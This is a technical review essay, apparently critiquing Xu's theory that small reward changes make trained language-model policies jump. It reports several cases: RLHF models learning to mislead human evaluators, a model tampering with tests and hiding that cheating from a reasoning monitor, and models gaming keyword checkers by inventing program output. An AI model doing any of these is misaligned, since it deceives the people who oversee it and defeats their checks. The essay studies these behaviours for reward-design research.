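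Unlike shaping, a length penalty can break ties between correct answers. Suppose two correct answers each earn a reward of 1, and we subtract 0.001 per token. If they have 50 and 200 tokens, their rewards become 0.95 and 0.80, so the shorter one is better. If we instead wrote the penalty as shaping, the potential would be −0.001 times the number of tokens so far. The whole penalty would then be added back at the end, when the potential returns to zero, and the two answers would still be tied.

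Xu treats the length penalty as a tie-breaker that makes the most concise correct answers the only best ones. In theory, any penalty above zero is enough, but with noise its size matters. If each reward can be wrong by up to 0.01, two answers are sure to stay in the right order only if their true rewards differ by more than 0.02. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, noise could still change the ranking of two correct answers that differ by 20 tokens or fewer. The penalty also doesn't separate correct answers of equal length, even if one has sound reasoning and the other doesn't. Discounting each token with γ below 1, which also favours shorter answers, has the same limitation.

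### Learned reward models

The measure-zero objection is more convincing for a learned reward model, a neural network that developers usually train on people's comparisons of answers. Its scores are fine-grained, so two different answers seldom get exactly the same one. But Xu's argument does not depend on exact ties here, since a reward model may give many different answers nearly equal scores.

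A small gap in reward may have the wrong sign. Suppose people rate one answer 0.05 higher than another on average, and the reward model's errors on the two answers are independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The model then ranks the worse answer higher about 43% of the time. If the real difference were 0.5, this would happen only about 4% of the time.

An optimal policy ignores this uncertainty. If developers retrain the reward model on new comparisons, many of the small gaps may change sign, and the optimal policy switches to a different answer wherever the gap between the top two answers does so.

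## What happens when the reward leaves out part of what is wanted?

A checker that makes no errors still gives C full marks, because its reward leaves out the soundness of the reasoning. Xu proves under what conditions a policy that is optimal for such an incomplete training reward is suboptimal for the true reward, which includes the missing part.

### When a perfect score falls short

Start with any policy that is optimal for the training reward. According to Xu, it is not optimal for the true reward if some action b in some state s meets three conditions:

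1. Action b is a best action in s under the training reward.
2. Action b has a positive *advantage* on the missing part. This means that taking b once in s and then following the policy earns more of the missing reward, on average, than following the policy from s onward.
3. The policy has some chance of reaching s.

The proof compares two plans that start in s. One follows the policy throughout, and the other takes b first and then follows the policy. Both earn the same training reward, because b is a best action and the policy acts optimally afterwards. The second plan earns more of the missing reward, so it earns more true reward, which is the training reward plus the missing reward. A standard theorem on policy improvement then implies that always taking b in s gives more true reward from s and no less from any other state. Since the policy sometimes reaches s, this change raises the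 average true reward.

Suppose again that the part missing from the reward subtracts 0.5 for C's invented justification. The table compares three policies that are all optimal under the checker's reward.

| Policy | Checker's reward | True reward | Advantage of A on the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally often | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Always C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 1 | 0 |

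The policy in the last row is optimal for both rewards. The proposition therefore doesn't imply that training will produce invented justifications, only that they lower the true reward if they appear. The checker's reward doesn't measure effort, so A, B and C are tied however hard each one is to write. Which of the three a model ends up giving also depends on the starting model and the training algorithm. Xu goes beyond the proposition in describing a model that ignores instructions as "choosing the path of least resistance".

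The three conditions can all hold only at a tie. If b were the only best action in s, an optimal policy would always take it, and b could not have a positive advantage over that policy. The proposition concerns a single fixed reward, though, so it doesn't involve a jump.

### How a small bonus can settle a tie

Xu proves in the tie-breaker proposition that if actions a and b tie in some state, for any ε above zero some reward within ε of the original makes b strictly better than a. Xu uses the same construction as in the proof of the jump, but raises b's Q-value by only ε/(1 + γ) to keep the change in reward within ε.

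An optimal policy's sensitivity to small changes in reward therefore makes it easy to steer as well as fragile. A deliberate bonus of 0.01 for A moves all the probability to A, just as an accidental extra 0.01 for C moves it all to C.

As with a length penalty, noise can cancel a bonus that is too small. The designer must also be able to detect the behaviour the bonus is meant to reward. A program can easily check whether an answer contains commas, but not whether its reasoning is sound. If the bonus goes to anything that looks like careful reasoning, C may earn it too, which would leave A and C tied. Similarly, penalizing one visible form of cheating can lead a model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

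A small bonus may also fail because the two actions did not earn equal rewards without it. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem if it ignores a formatting instruction and a 55% chance if it follows the instruction. With a reward of 1 for a correct solution and a bonus of 0.1 for following the instruction, following it earns 0.65 on average and ignoring it earns 0.70. The bonus would have to exceed 0.15 to make following the instruction the better choice.

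### When the worse answer earns more

In that last example, the reward is *misdirected*, meaning that the unwanted behaviour earns more than the wanted one. No optimal policy behaves well under a misdirected reward, whereas some do when the two behaviours earn the same.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a flawed reward as a weighted average of an answer's true quality and a spurious feature that people happen to reward. Suppose the spurious feature is a confident tone. Answer A has a quality of 1 and a tone of 0, while answer C has a quality of 0.5 and a tone of 1. Which answer gets the higher reward depends on the weight given to quality.

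| Weight on quality | Reward for A | Reward for C | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | tie |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | C |

The tie occurs at only one weight. When the weight is 0.6, C leads by 0.1, and reward errors below 0.05 can't remove that lead. The policy is stable, but it always gives the wrong answer. This stability is harmful because small corrections to the reward have no effect.

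Both kinds of flaw allow *reward hacking* as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines it. The paper calls a training reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected true total. The checker in the four-answer example fails this test. A policy that answers A 90% of the time and D otherwise scores 0.9 on both rewards. If it switches to always answering C, the checker's reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 0.5.

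Skalse and colleagues show that this usually remains possible even when the reward overlooks only small distinctions. If policies may divide probability between actions in any way, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of the two is constant. So the true reward can fall while the training score rises, even when a tie leaves a good optimal policy available.

### Persuasive answers and partly wrong programs

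Xu applies this theory to several published experiments, including those in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Wen and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

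For the questions, the reward came from a model trained on human judgments. One version was trained on judgments of similar arguments, and a more general one on people's preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two simplest tests of each problem and 0 otherwise. The problems had 34 tests on average.

In all three cases, people approved more of the outputs after training, but correctness barely changed. The table also shows how often people approved outputs for problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

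| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming reward does create a tie, because a correct program and one that passes only the two simple tests both earn 1. The tests also ignore readability, and the incorrect programs became harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more complex structure. The tie allowed this change but doesn't explain why the programs became less readable rather than more.

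For the questions, a misdirected reward is the more likely explanation. The reward models learned from people's judgments, so a persuasive wrong answer could receive a higher reward than a correct answer with a weak argument. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded only the correct choice, so good and bad arguments for the same answer received the same reward. Correctness improved, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This suggests that the learned rewards had favoured persuasive arguments, since such arguments did not become the norm when they were rewarded the same as others.

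Xu interprets Wen and colleagues' result as a possible discontinuous jump from a faithful style to a persuasive one. But a gradual move toward answers with higher rewards would give the same result, because Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training, not models trained on two nearly identical rewards.

### Better at mathematics, worse at following instructions

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, studied a different kind of omission. They built a test of 420 mathematics problems with one, two or three added constraints, such as using no commas, answering in Chinese or ending with an exact phrase. A program checks whether each response meets the constraints. The best of the 23 reasoning models they tested met all the constraints in 50.71% of its responses.

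They also trained four base models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Imitation here means training the model to copy a stronger model's worked solutions, without any reward. Correctness is the average score on separate mathematics tests.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness | All constraints met |
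|---|---|---|
| None | 13.59% | 15.95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 28.39% | 10.48% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format bonus | 24.80% | 14.52% |
| Imitation | 23.10% | 7.86% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 32.82% | 7.62% |

Reinforcement learning doubled one model's correctness at mathematics, but the number of its responses that met every constraint fell from 67 to 44 out of 420. The other three models also improved at mathematics, and the number of their responses that met every constraint fell by only two, four and eight. These small drops could easily be due to chance, so most of the evidence that training makes models much worse at following constraints comes from the first model.

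In Xu's account, a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not it follows the instructions, so the reward does not help preserve instruction-following. Following and ignoring the instructions would earn equal reward on average only if following them had no effect on correctness. Fu and colleagues found that adding constraints usually made models less accurate, with Qwen3-14B's correctness dropping from 71.43% to 64.29%. If following the constraints caused that drop, a reward for correctness alone would be misdirected, because it would favour ignoring them.

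The training itself may have involved neither a tie nor a misdirected reward. Fu and colleagues don't mention any constraints of this kind in the training problems. If there were none, no response gained or lost reward by ignoring one, and the model's behaviour on prompts with constraints would be a side effect of training on prompts without them. Xu's proposition would not explain that behaviour, because it assumes a policy that is optimal in every state, including states that training never visited.

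The imitation result also suggests that the reward is not the cause. Obedience fell to 7.86% when the model only copied solutions, which is lower than after reinforcement learning alone. Imitation uses no reward, so a theory about rewards cannot explain that drop.

The format bonus gave 0.1 for including the special markers that separate reasoning from the final answer. With this bonus, Qwen2.5-7B met all the constraints in 61 responses instead of 44, but its correctness fell by 3.59 percentage points. The smaller general model met them all in 46 responses instead of 40, and the two models specialized in mathematics did not improve. Because the bonus did not reward obeying the user, these results don't show what a tie-breaker that rewarded obedience would do.

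### Forgetting as an alternative explanation

Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) traces work on this problem back to 1989 and applies the idea to reasoning models that lose general abilities. The decline in obedience could be another case, in which changes to the network that help with mathematics also damage obedience. The incomplete reward would still play a part, because a reward for obedience would have counteracted the loss.

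*RL's Razor* (2025) offers some support for this view. It covers dozens of models trained by imitation, or by reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities had moved from the original's. Imitation caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, as Fu and colleagues also found for obedience in Qwen2.5-7B. The curve fits gradual drift but doesn't rule out jumps, since a policy that jumped would lie further along the same curve.

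Other studies disagree about how much models forget during reinforcement learning. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), models trained on chat and then on mathematics, or in the reverse order, usually got worse at whichever they had learned first. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports only modest forgetting across a sequence of reasoning tasks with checkable answers. On one puzzle task, the model kept improving while it trained on later tasks. The proposed explanation is that the tasks share methods of reasoning, so learning one helps with the others. Solving equations and avoiding commas may have much less in common, so learning one may not help with the other.

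Fu and colleagues suggest another cause: long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer. They made a small reasoning model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The model met fewer constraints as its reasoning grew, even though it was not trained further and so the reward had not changed. When they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B met all the constraints in 59.29% of cases, up from 43.81%, but its correctness fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. In many cases, then, the model could still follow the instruction but failed to when it appeared only before the reasoning.

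### Paying for the right length

Xu's main example of a successful tie-breaker is Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, who trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to control the length of its reasoning. Each prompt asked for a certain number of tokens, chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested tokens − actual tokens|

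The best correct answer is therefore the one with exactly the requested length. After 700 training steps, the average length of the model's answers to mathematics problems was within about 3% of the requested length.

The penalty is small for each token but adds up over a whole answer. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and missing it by more than 3,333 lowers the reward by more than a correct answer raises it. The penalty can therefore do more than choose between equally good answers. Suppose the prompt asks for 500 tokens, but the model could think for 2,000. The extra 1,500 tokens lower the reward by 0.45, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 45 percentage points. On hard problems, the model must often give up some accuracy to meet the target.

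Xu says that length control didn't reduce reasoning performance, but compares the model only with an earlier version of it and with a method that imposes a hard limit on length. Aggarwal and Welleck found that the model was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained without length targets.

The second version, which sets a maximum length instead of an exact one, is closer to a pure tie-breaker. It multiplies the reward for correctness by a factor that is larger for shorter answers. A wrong answer gets no reward whatever its length, so length affects only the ranking of correct answers. This version matched the accuracy of the model without length targets.

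These results show that a designer can get the desired behaviour by adding a missing requirement to the reward, provided that a program can measure that requirement. They don't show that a tiny bonus would have been enough.

### A jump or a slope?

Xu suggests that a small bonus for a format can make behaviour "snap" to it instead of shifting gradually. This is correct for an exactly optimal policy when the actions are otherwise tied. The claim is about how the final policy depends on the size of the bonus, not how fast a model changes during training.

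Length control improved gradually during training, at least in part. When Aggarwal and Welleck trained for another 500 steps, the typical length error (root mean square) on mathematics problems fell from 18.44% to 10.04%. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Korean company Naver, describes teaching length control with about 300 steps of training under the same exact-length penalty. Neither result contradicts Xu's theorem, because a training algorithm can move slowly toward an optimum that is far from where it started.

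Researchers could test whether compliance jumps or rises gradually by training the same model with format bonuses of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and repeating each run with several random seeds. If the formats otherwise earn equal reward and training reaches the optimum, all three positive bonuses should produce almost complete compliance. If compliance instead rises steadily with the bonus, the response is gradual, at least for the amount of training the models received.

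None of the three studies did this. Fu and colleagues compared a bonus of 0.1 with no bonus, but the bonus was not for obedience. Aggarwal and Welleck used a single penalty weight and didn't tune it extensively. Wen and colleagues used reward models that differed in many ways at once. The results are compatible with jumps but don't demonstrate any. Experiments that change a reward slightly and retrain the model test for jumps more directly.

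*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) also reports sudden changes, but they have a different cause. In some simulated tasks, the true reward dropped abruptly once the trained model exceeded a certain size, while the training reward went up. The reward function was the same for every model size, so the increase in capability caused the drop. Such a drop doesn't require a tie between actions either, since the worse behaviour earned more training reward.

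Another task in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* is a closer example of an incomplete reward with a near-tie. The training reward for managing a simulated pandemic counted infections and the severity of social distancing but left out political damage. As the testing rate increased, the training reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell only slightly.

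## Do trained models change sharply when the reward changes slightly?

Xu tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters that handles both text and images. The model went through reinforcement learning on three kinds of prompts: safety, human values and general tasks. A separate reward model scored the answers to each kind. Xu compares three runs:

- Model-1 is the reference.
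- Model-2 had the same prompts in the same proportions, but a slightly modified safety reward model.
- Model-3 had the same reward models as Model-1, but about 200 fewer prompts. Human annotators had found the missing prompts hard to classify as either unsafe or normal.

On outside benchmarks for safety and human values, Model-2 and Model-3 performed very differently from Model-1. Xu considers this strong evidence that a small change in reward can shift the final policy.

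### The effective reward

The theorems described so far concern a single reward function, but this model had three. Xu therefore assumes that the trained model behaves as if it were maximizing one *effective reward*, a weighted average of the three:

R_eff(s, a) = w₁(s) × R₁(s, a) + w₂(s) × R₂(s, a) + w₃(s) × R₃(s, a)

The weights depend on the text so far and always add up to 1. On a plainly dangerous request, for example, the safety reward would have most of the weight. If no single reward changes by more than ε, their weighted average can't either, so the earlier results still apply, including the jump at ties.

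Suppose a prompt about household chemicals could be either a safety prompt or a general one. The table gives made-up rewards for refusing and answering under two slightly different sets of weights.

| Response | Safety reward | General reward | Effective reward, weights 0.50 and 0.50 | Effective reward, weights 0.52 and 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.612 |
| Answer | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.600 | 0.596 |

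With equal weights, the two responses tie. A modified safety reward model might raise the safety reward for refusing by 0.02, which would break the tie. A small shift in the weights would also break it, and removing ambiguous prompts could cause such a shift. Xu's theorems for several rewards keep the weights fixed, so they don't directly cover Model-3. However, shifting the weights changes the effective reward, and the theorems for a single reward cover that.

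In training, each prompt belongs to one class and only that class's reward model scores the answers, so the algorithm never computes an effective reward. As Xu notes, maximizing the effective reward matches the real training objective if, for instance, all classes have the same distribution of prompts and each class's weight equals its share of the data. If the class is instead obvious from the prompt, the natural weights are 1 for that class and 0 for the others. Changing the safety reward model should then not change the best answers to human-value prompts.

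Yet the human-value benchmarks shifted too. Ambiguous prompts could explain this, but so could using one network for all the answers, since an update that changes the answer to one prompt also changes the answers to others. The reward-to-policy map has no such side effects, because an ideal policy can choose its action in each state independently.

### What the experiment leaves open

Xu does not say how much the safety reward model changed. The theorems measure a change in reward by its largest size on any answer, and a change that is small on average can still be large on a few answers. Without knowing the largest change, we can't tell whether the reward also changed a lot or only the policy did.

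Xu also reports no repeated runs with the same reward, so the differences could partly reflect chance. Two software frameworks gave similar training curves and final performance, which suggests that the training was fairly reproducible, but Xu gives no figures for this. The published comparison covers only outside benchmarks. If the policy had jumped between tied behaviours, the models should still score about equally under the original reward models, and the comparison doesn't show whether they do. (The runs also included a small KL penalty, which should soften any jump.)

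The paper's abstract says these experiments further validate the theory, but its limitations section says the work lacks systematic empirical tests of its quantitative predictions.

In two other experiments that Xu reviews, it is also unclear how much the reward changed. Baker and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. They added a penalty whenever a monitor detected an intention to cheat in the model's written reasoning. The model then passed more tests honestly, but its remaining cheating almost never showed up in its reasoning. Xu calls this an abrupt policy shift but grants that the size of the change in reward is unknown. Liang and colleagues found that removing one dataset from the training mix changed performance on many tests. Xu treats this result as only suggestive, because removing the dataset might have changed the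 effective reward by a large amount.

### How different are two runs with the same reward?

Even a single trained model gets different scores when researchers test it repeatedly. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in sampling answers. The scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points and varied most on two small mathematics tests of 30 and 40 problems. Chance alone can produce much of this variation. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score has a standard deviation of about 8 points. Changing the hardware also moved one model's score by up to 8 points.

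Average accuracy varies much less between training runs if the tests are large. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model three times with DAPO, a common RLVR algorithm. The runs differed only in the order of the data and the sampled answers, and their average scores over 14 benchmarks were 84.64%, 84.18% and 84.79%. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code, the standard deviation across three runs was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. In *SD-Search* (2026), it was 0.8 points across five runs of a smaller model that answers questions using a search tool.

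*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical runs of a model that carries out programming tasks. Their scores varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks, but most of that variation came from the evaluation, not the training.

However, similar average scores can hide differences between runs. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), the overall scores of three runs had a standard deviation of only 0.03 points. Each overall score was the mean of a mathematics score and a general score, which had standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.24. If these two scores had varied independently, the overall score would have had a standard deviation of about 0.18. The runs that did better at mathematics must therefore have done worse on the general tests, although with only three runs this may be a coincidence.

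Behaviour that the reward ignores can vary far more than accuracy. In *QLPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model three times with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Accuracy was 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while the average answer was 9,256 tokens long with a standard deviation of 1,076. Relative to the mean, length varied about 16 times as much as accuracy. The reward depended only on correctness, so long and short correct answers received the same reward, and we would expect lengths to differ if chance determines which of these equally rewarded answers the model learns to favour.

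Such variation may also have causes other than ties in the reward. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model learned from worked examples, without any reward. Across three runs that differed only in their seed, the share of responses that never gave the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. All three runs reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and at about the same length. In an older case, the Atari agents of Schaul and colleagues kept switching preferred actions late in training, although the reward function did not change and their scores held steady.

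Small changes to the algorithm can also have drastic effects. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) kept the reward fixed and changed only a clipping threshold, which limits how much a token's probability can change between batches of new answers. A 3-billion-parameter model collapsed with the stricter threshold, which should have made training safer. The paper traces such collapses to how updates redistribute probability among tokens. For instance, lowering the probability of a likely token raises the probability of unlikely ones, and the text can gradually become nonsense.

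For these reasons, comparing one run under each reward is a weak test of whether the change in reward had an effect. If a safety benchmark had a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 points, two runs with exactly the same reward would differ by 4 points or more about 35% of the time. The small variation in the accuracy studies suggests that a 10-point difference on a large benchmark would be hard to attribute to chance. But those studies measured mostly mathematics, code and factual questions, and safety behaviour under learned reward models may vary more.

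### Errors that average out and errors that persist

Another way to test sensitivity is to add errors to the reward on purpose. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of correct ones, regardless of what the answers look like. On average, wrong answers earn ρ⁺ and correct ones earn 1 − ρ⁻. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With such random errors, correct answers are still tied, and they remain the best answers as long as J is positive. If J is zero, the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and if J is negative, wrong answers receive higher rewards.

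Training uses only a limited number of samples, though, so independent errors can favour one tied behaviour by chance. If the checker rejects 10% of correct answers, the average reward over 100 answers of one type has a standard deviation of 0.03, which falls to 0.003 over 10,000 answers. A persistent error does not shrink with more answers. Suppose the checker rejects answers of type A one percentage point more often than answers of type B. The random error in comparing the two equals this bias after about 1,800 answers of each type and is only a third as large after about 16,000, so a long run can pick up a bias that random error can obscure in a short one.

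Random errors mostly slow learning, according to the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey. In one of them, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, compared with 75.85% without flips. A policy that was optimal for each question separately would have answered the flipped questions wrongly. The model did well on new problems because what it learned from the other 60% carried over. The errors averaged out across questions, which can't happen in a theory that treats every state separately.

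This tolerance has limits, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, even though J was 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and used a KL penalty without clipping. A brief test with clipping recovered about 6 points.

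*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the two error rates separately for a model that writes programs. The best average score on the unit tests was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30% and 0.851 when both were 40%. All the runs used the same seed, and some noisier settings beat cleaner ones, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are weak evidence of an effect.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with persistent ones, which depend on some feature of the answer. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can always determine the correct answer. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on new problems. Before training, accuracy was 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

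| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a certain formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
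| Rejects correct answers without that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The worst results came from persistent errors that accept wrong answers. When the checker accepted anything containing "Certainly", the models began their answers with that word and kept most of their correct arithmetic, but the reward gave little incentive to improve it. When it accepted anything containing "python", they wrote what looked like a computer program and then made up its output. The main experiments showed the same pattern when repeated with three seeds.

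Both keywords create the same kind of tie. An answer with the keyword earns 1 whether it is right or wrong, so a policy that includes the word and does the arithmetic correctly can be optimal. The reward-to-policy map therefore does not explain why one word stalls progress and the other destroys it. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often a behaviour initially occurs and whether it usually accompanies correct answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the error did not affect the model's training, even though the error changed which policies were optimal.

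Egashira and colleagues also varied how often this error occurred, which comes closer to testing sharpness. In one version, a wrong answer containing "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, and in another only 50%. In theory, any figure below 100% leaves correct answers strictly better than wrong ones, so optimal accuracy should switch abruptly at 100%. In practice, training collapsed at 100%, was much slower at 80% but did not fully collapse, and was close to normal at 50%. At 80%, Qwen's performance first fell and then began to recover after about 100 steps, though it was still below normal when training ended. With "Certainly", results also improved as the error became less frequent. These results don't look like an abrupt switch at 100%, but three levels are too few to show the shape of the curve, and none of the changes in the error's frequency was small.

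### When the reward is pure noise

In the extreme case, a coin toss decides the reward. Every answer, right or wrong, then earns 1/2 on average, so every policy is optimal. The theory therefore does not restrict which policy training produces, so the result must depend entirely on the starting model, the algorithm and chance.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that training with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi recount that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on a newer competition test. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, which limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. The upper limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so a token with probability 0.5 can gain more than one with probability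 0.01. Random updates could therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies, including a useful one to reason in code.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes instead that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculations, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account. Its analysis of the network's internal activity indicates that training on uninformative rewards activates memorized answers. It found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

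*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes both explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. In their account, an accurate model produces few wrong answers, so random rewards rarely reinforce one. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and evaluations.

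*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems and many repeated runs to compare two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved on to more selected data. Each was then trained 16 times, on the same stored answers and with the same random rewards as the other. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the accuracy of the sampled answers can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably.

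The spread between their runs matters more here than the average. The later model started at 13.5% and gained an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs, or 72 points in total. Its best run reached 80%, a gain of 66.5 points, so the other 15 runs together gained only about 5.5. In another experiment, 32 runs started at 20.5%, and the best reached 68.5%, but only when the prompts included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A researcher who ran either experiment once could have concluded that random rewards do nothing or that they greatly improve the model.

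These runs show how much a policy can change by chance when the reward is uninformative. They don't test whether a small change in reward changes the policy, because the reward was equally uninformative in every run. They also don't establish why Qwen improved on MATH-500. Memorization can't explain gains on newly made arithmetic problems, but it may still explain much of the MATH-500 improvement.

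### Why stable accuracy does not refute the theory

In most of these experiments, moderate random errors barely changed accuracy. The theory of policy cliffs predicts this, because a small error moves an optimal policy only among correct answers, as in the four-answer example.

In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, models trained with a perfect checker often began formulas with a common marker. When the checker rejected correct answers with the marker, the models learned to avoid it. Qwen's accuracy was 85.2% after training with this checker and 85.1% after training with the opposite one, which rejected correct answers without the marker. An accuracy test can't distinguish these two models, although their rewards favoured opposite formats.

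An extreme version of this error rejected every correct answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its performance recovered after a delay. OLMo instead filled its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misidentify their language. In both cases, the persistent error changed how the model wrote but didn't prevent it from learning arithmetic. However, these errors changed the reward for some answers by a full point, so the results don't show that a tiny error is enough to change behaviour.

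The way GRPO normalizes rewards could amplify tiny errors. The algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for all answers to the same prompt, and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting score determines how strongly the answer is reinforced. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct and earn a reward of 1, but four receive an extra 0.001 by mistake. The average is then 1.0005 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so those four answers score +1 and the others score −1, the same as if four answers had been right and four wrong. In practice, a small constant added to the standard deviation reduces the effect somewhat. If the group also contains wrong answers, the standard deviation is much larger and the extra 0.001 hardly matters.

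The amplification therefore occurs on prompts where the model already answers correctly every time and the remaining choice is between tied answers. Xu's runs used group normalization with eight answers per prompt, so a similar effect could have contributed to the differences between the models. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so comparing the two algorithms would show how much of any sensitivity comes from it.

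### An experiment that could test the theory

The earlier idea of training one model with several sizes of format bonus could also show whether an action gap protects against small changes. Suppose a model can solve equations by substitution or elimination, both methods are equally likely to give a correct answer, and a program can tell them apart. Each run would give substitution a bonus of 0, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. In a second set of runs, elimination would also earn an extra 0.05 from the start, giving it a known lead.

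The table shows what an exactly optimal policy would do in each case, and what a gradual response would look like instead.

| Bonus for substitution | Optimal policy, styles tied | Optimal policy, elimination leads by 0.05 | Gradual response, styles tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | either style | elimination | no shift |
| 0.001 | substitution | elimination | almost no shift |
| 0.01 | substitution | elimination | small shift |
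| 0.1 | substitution | substitution | larger shift |

The distance between two policies should be the total variation distance between their shares of each style. Two models will almost never write the same long answer word for word, so a distance between complete answers would be close to 1 even for models that reason in the same way. With two styles, the distance is the difference between the two models' shares of answers that use substitution. If each model writes 1,000 answers, sampling adds an error of only about 0.02 to this difference.

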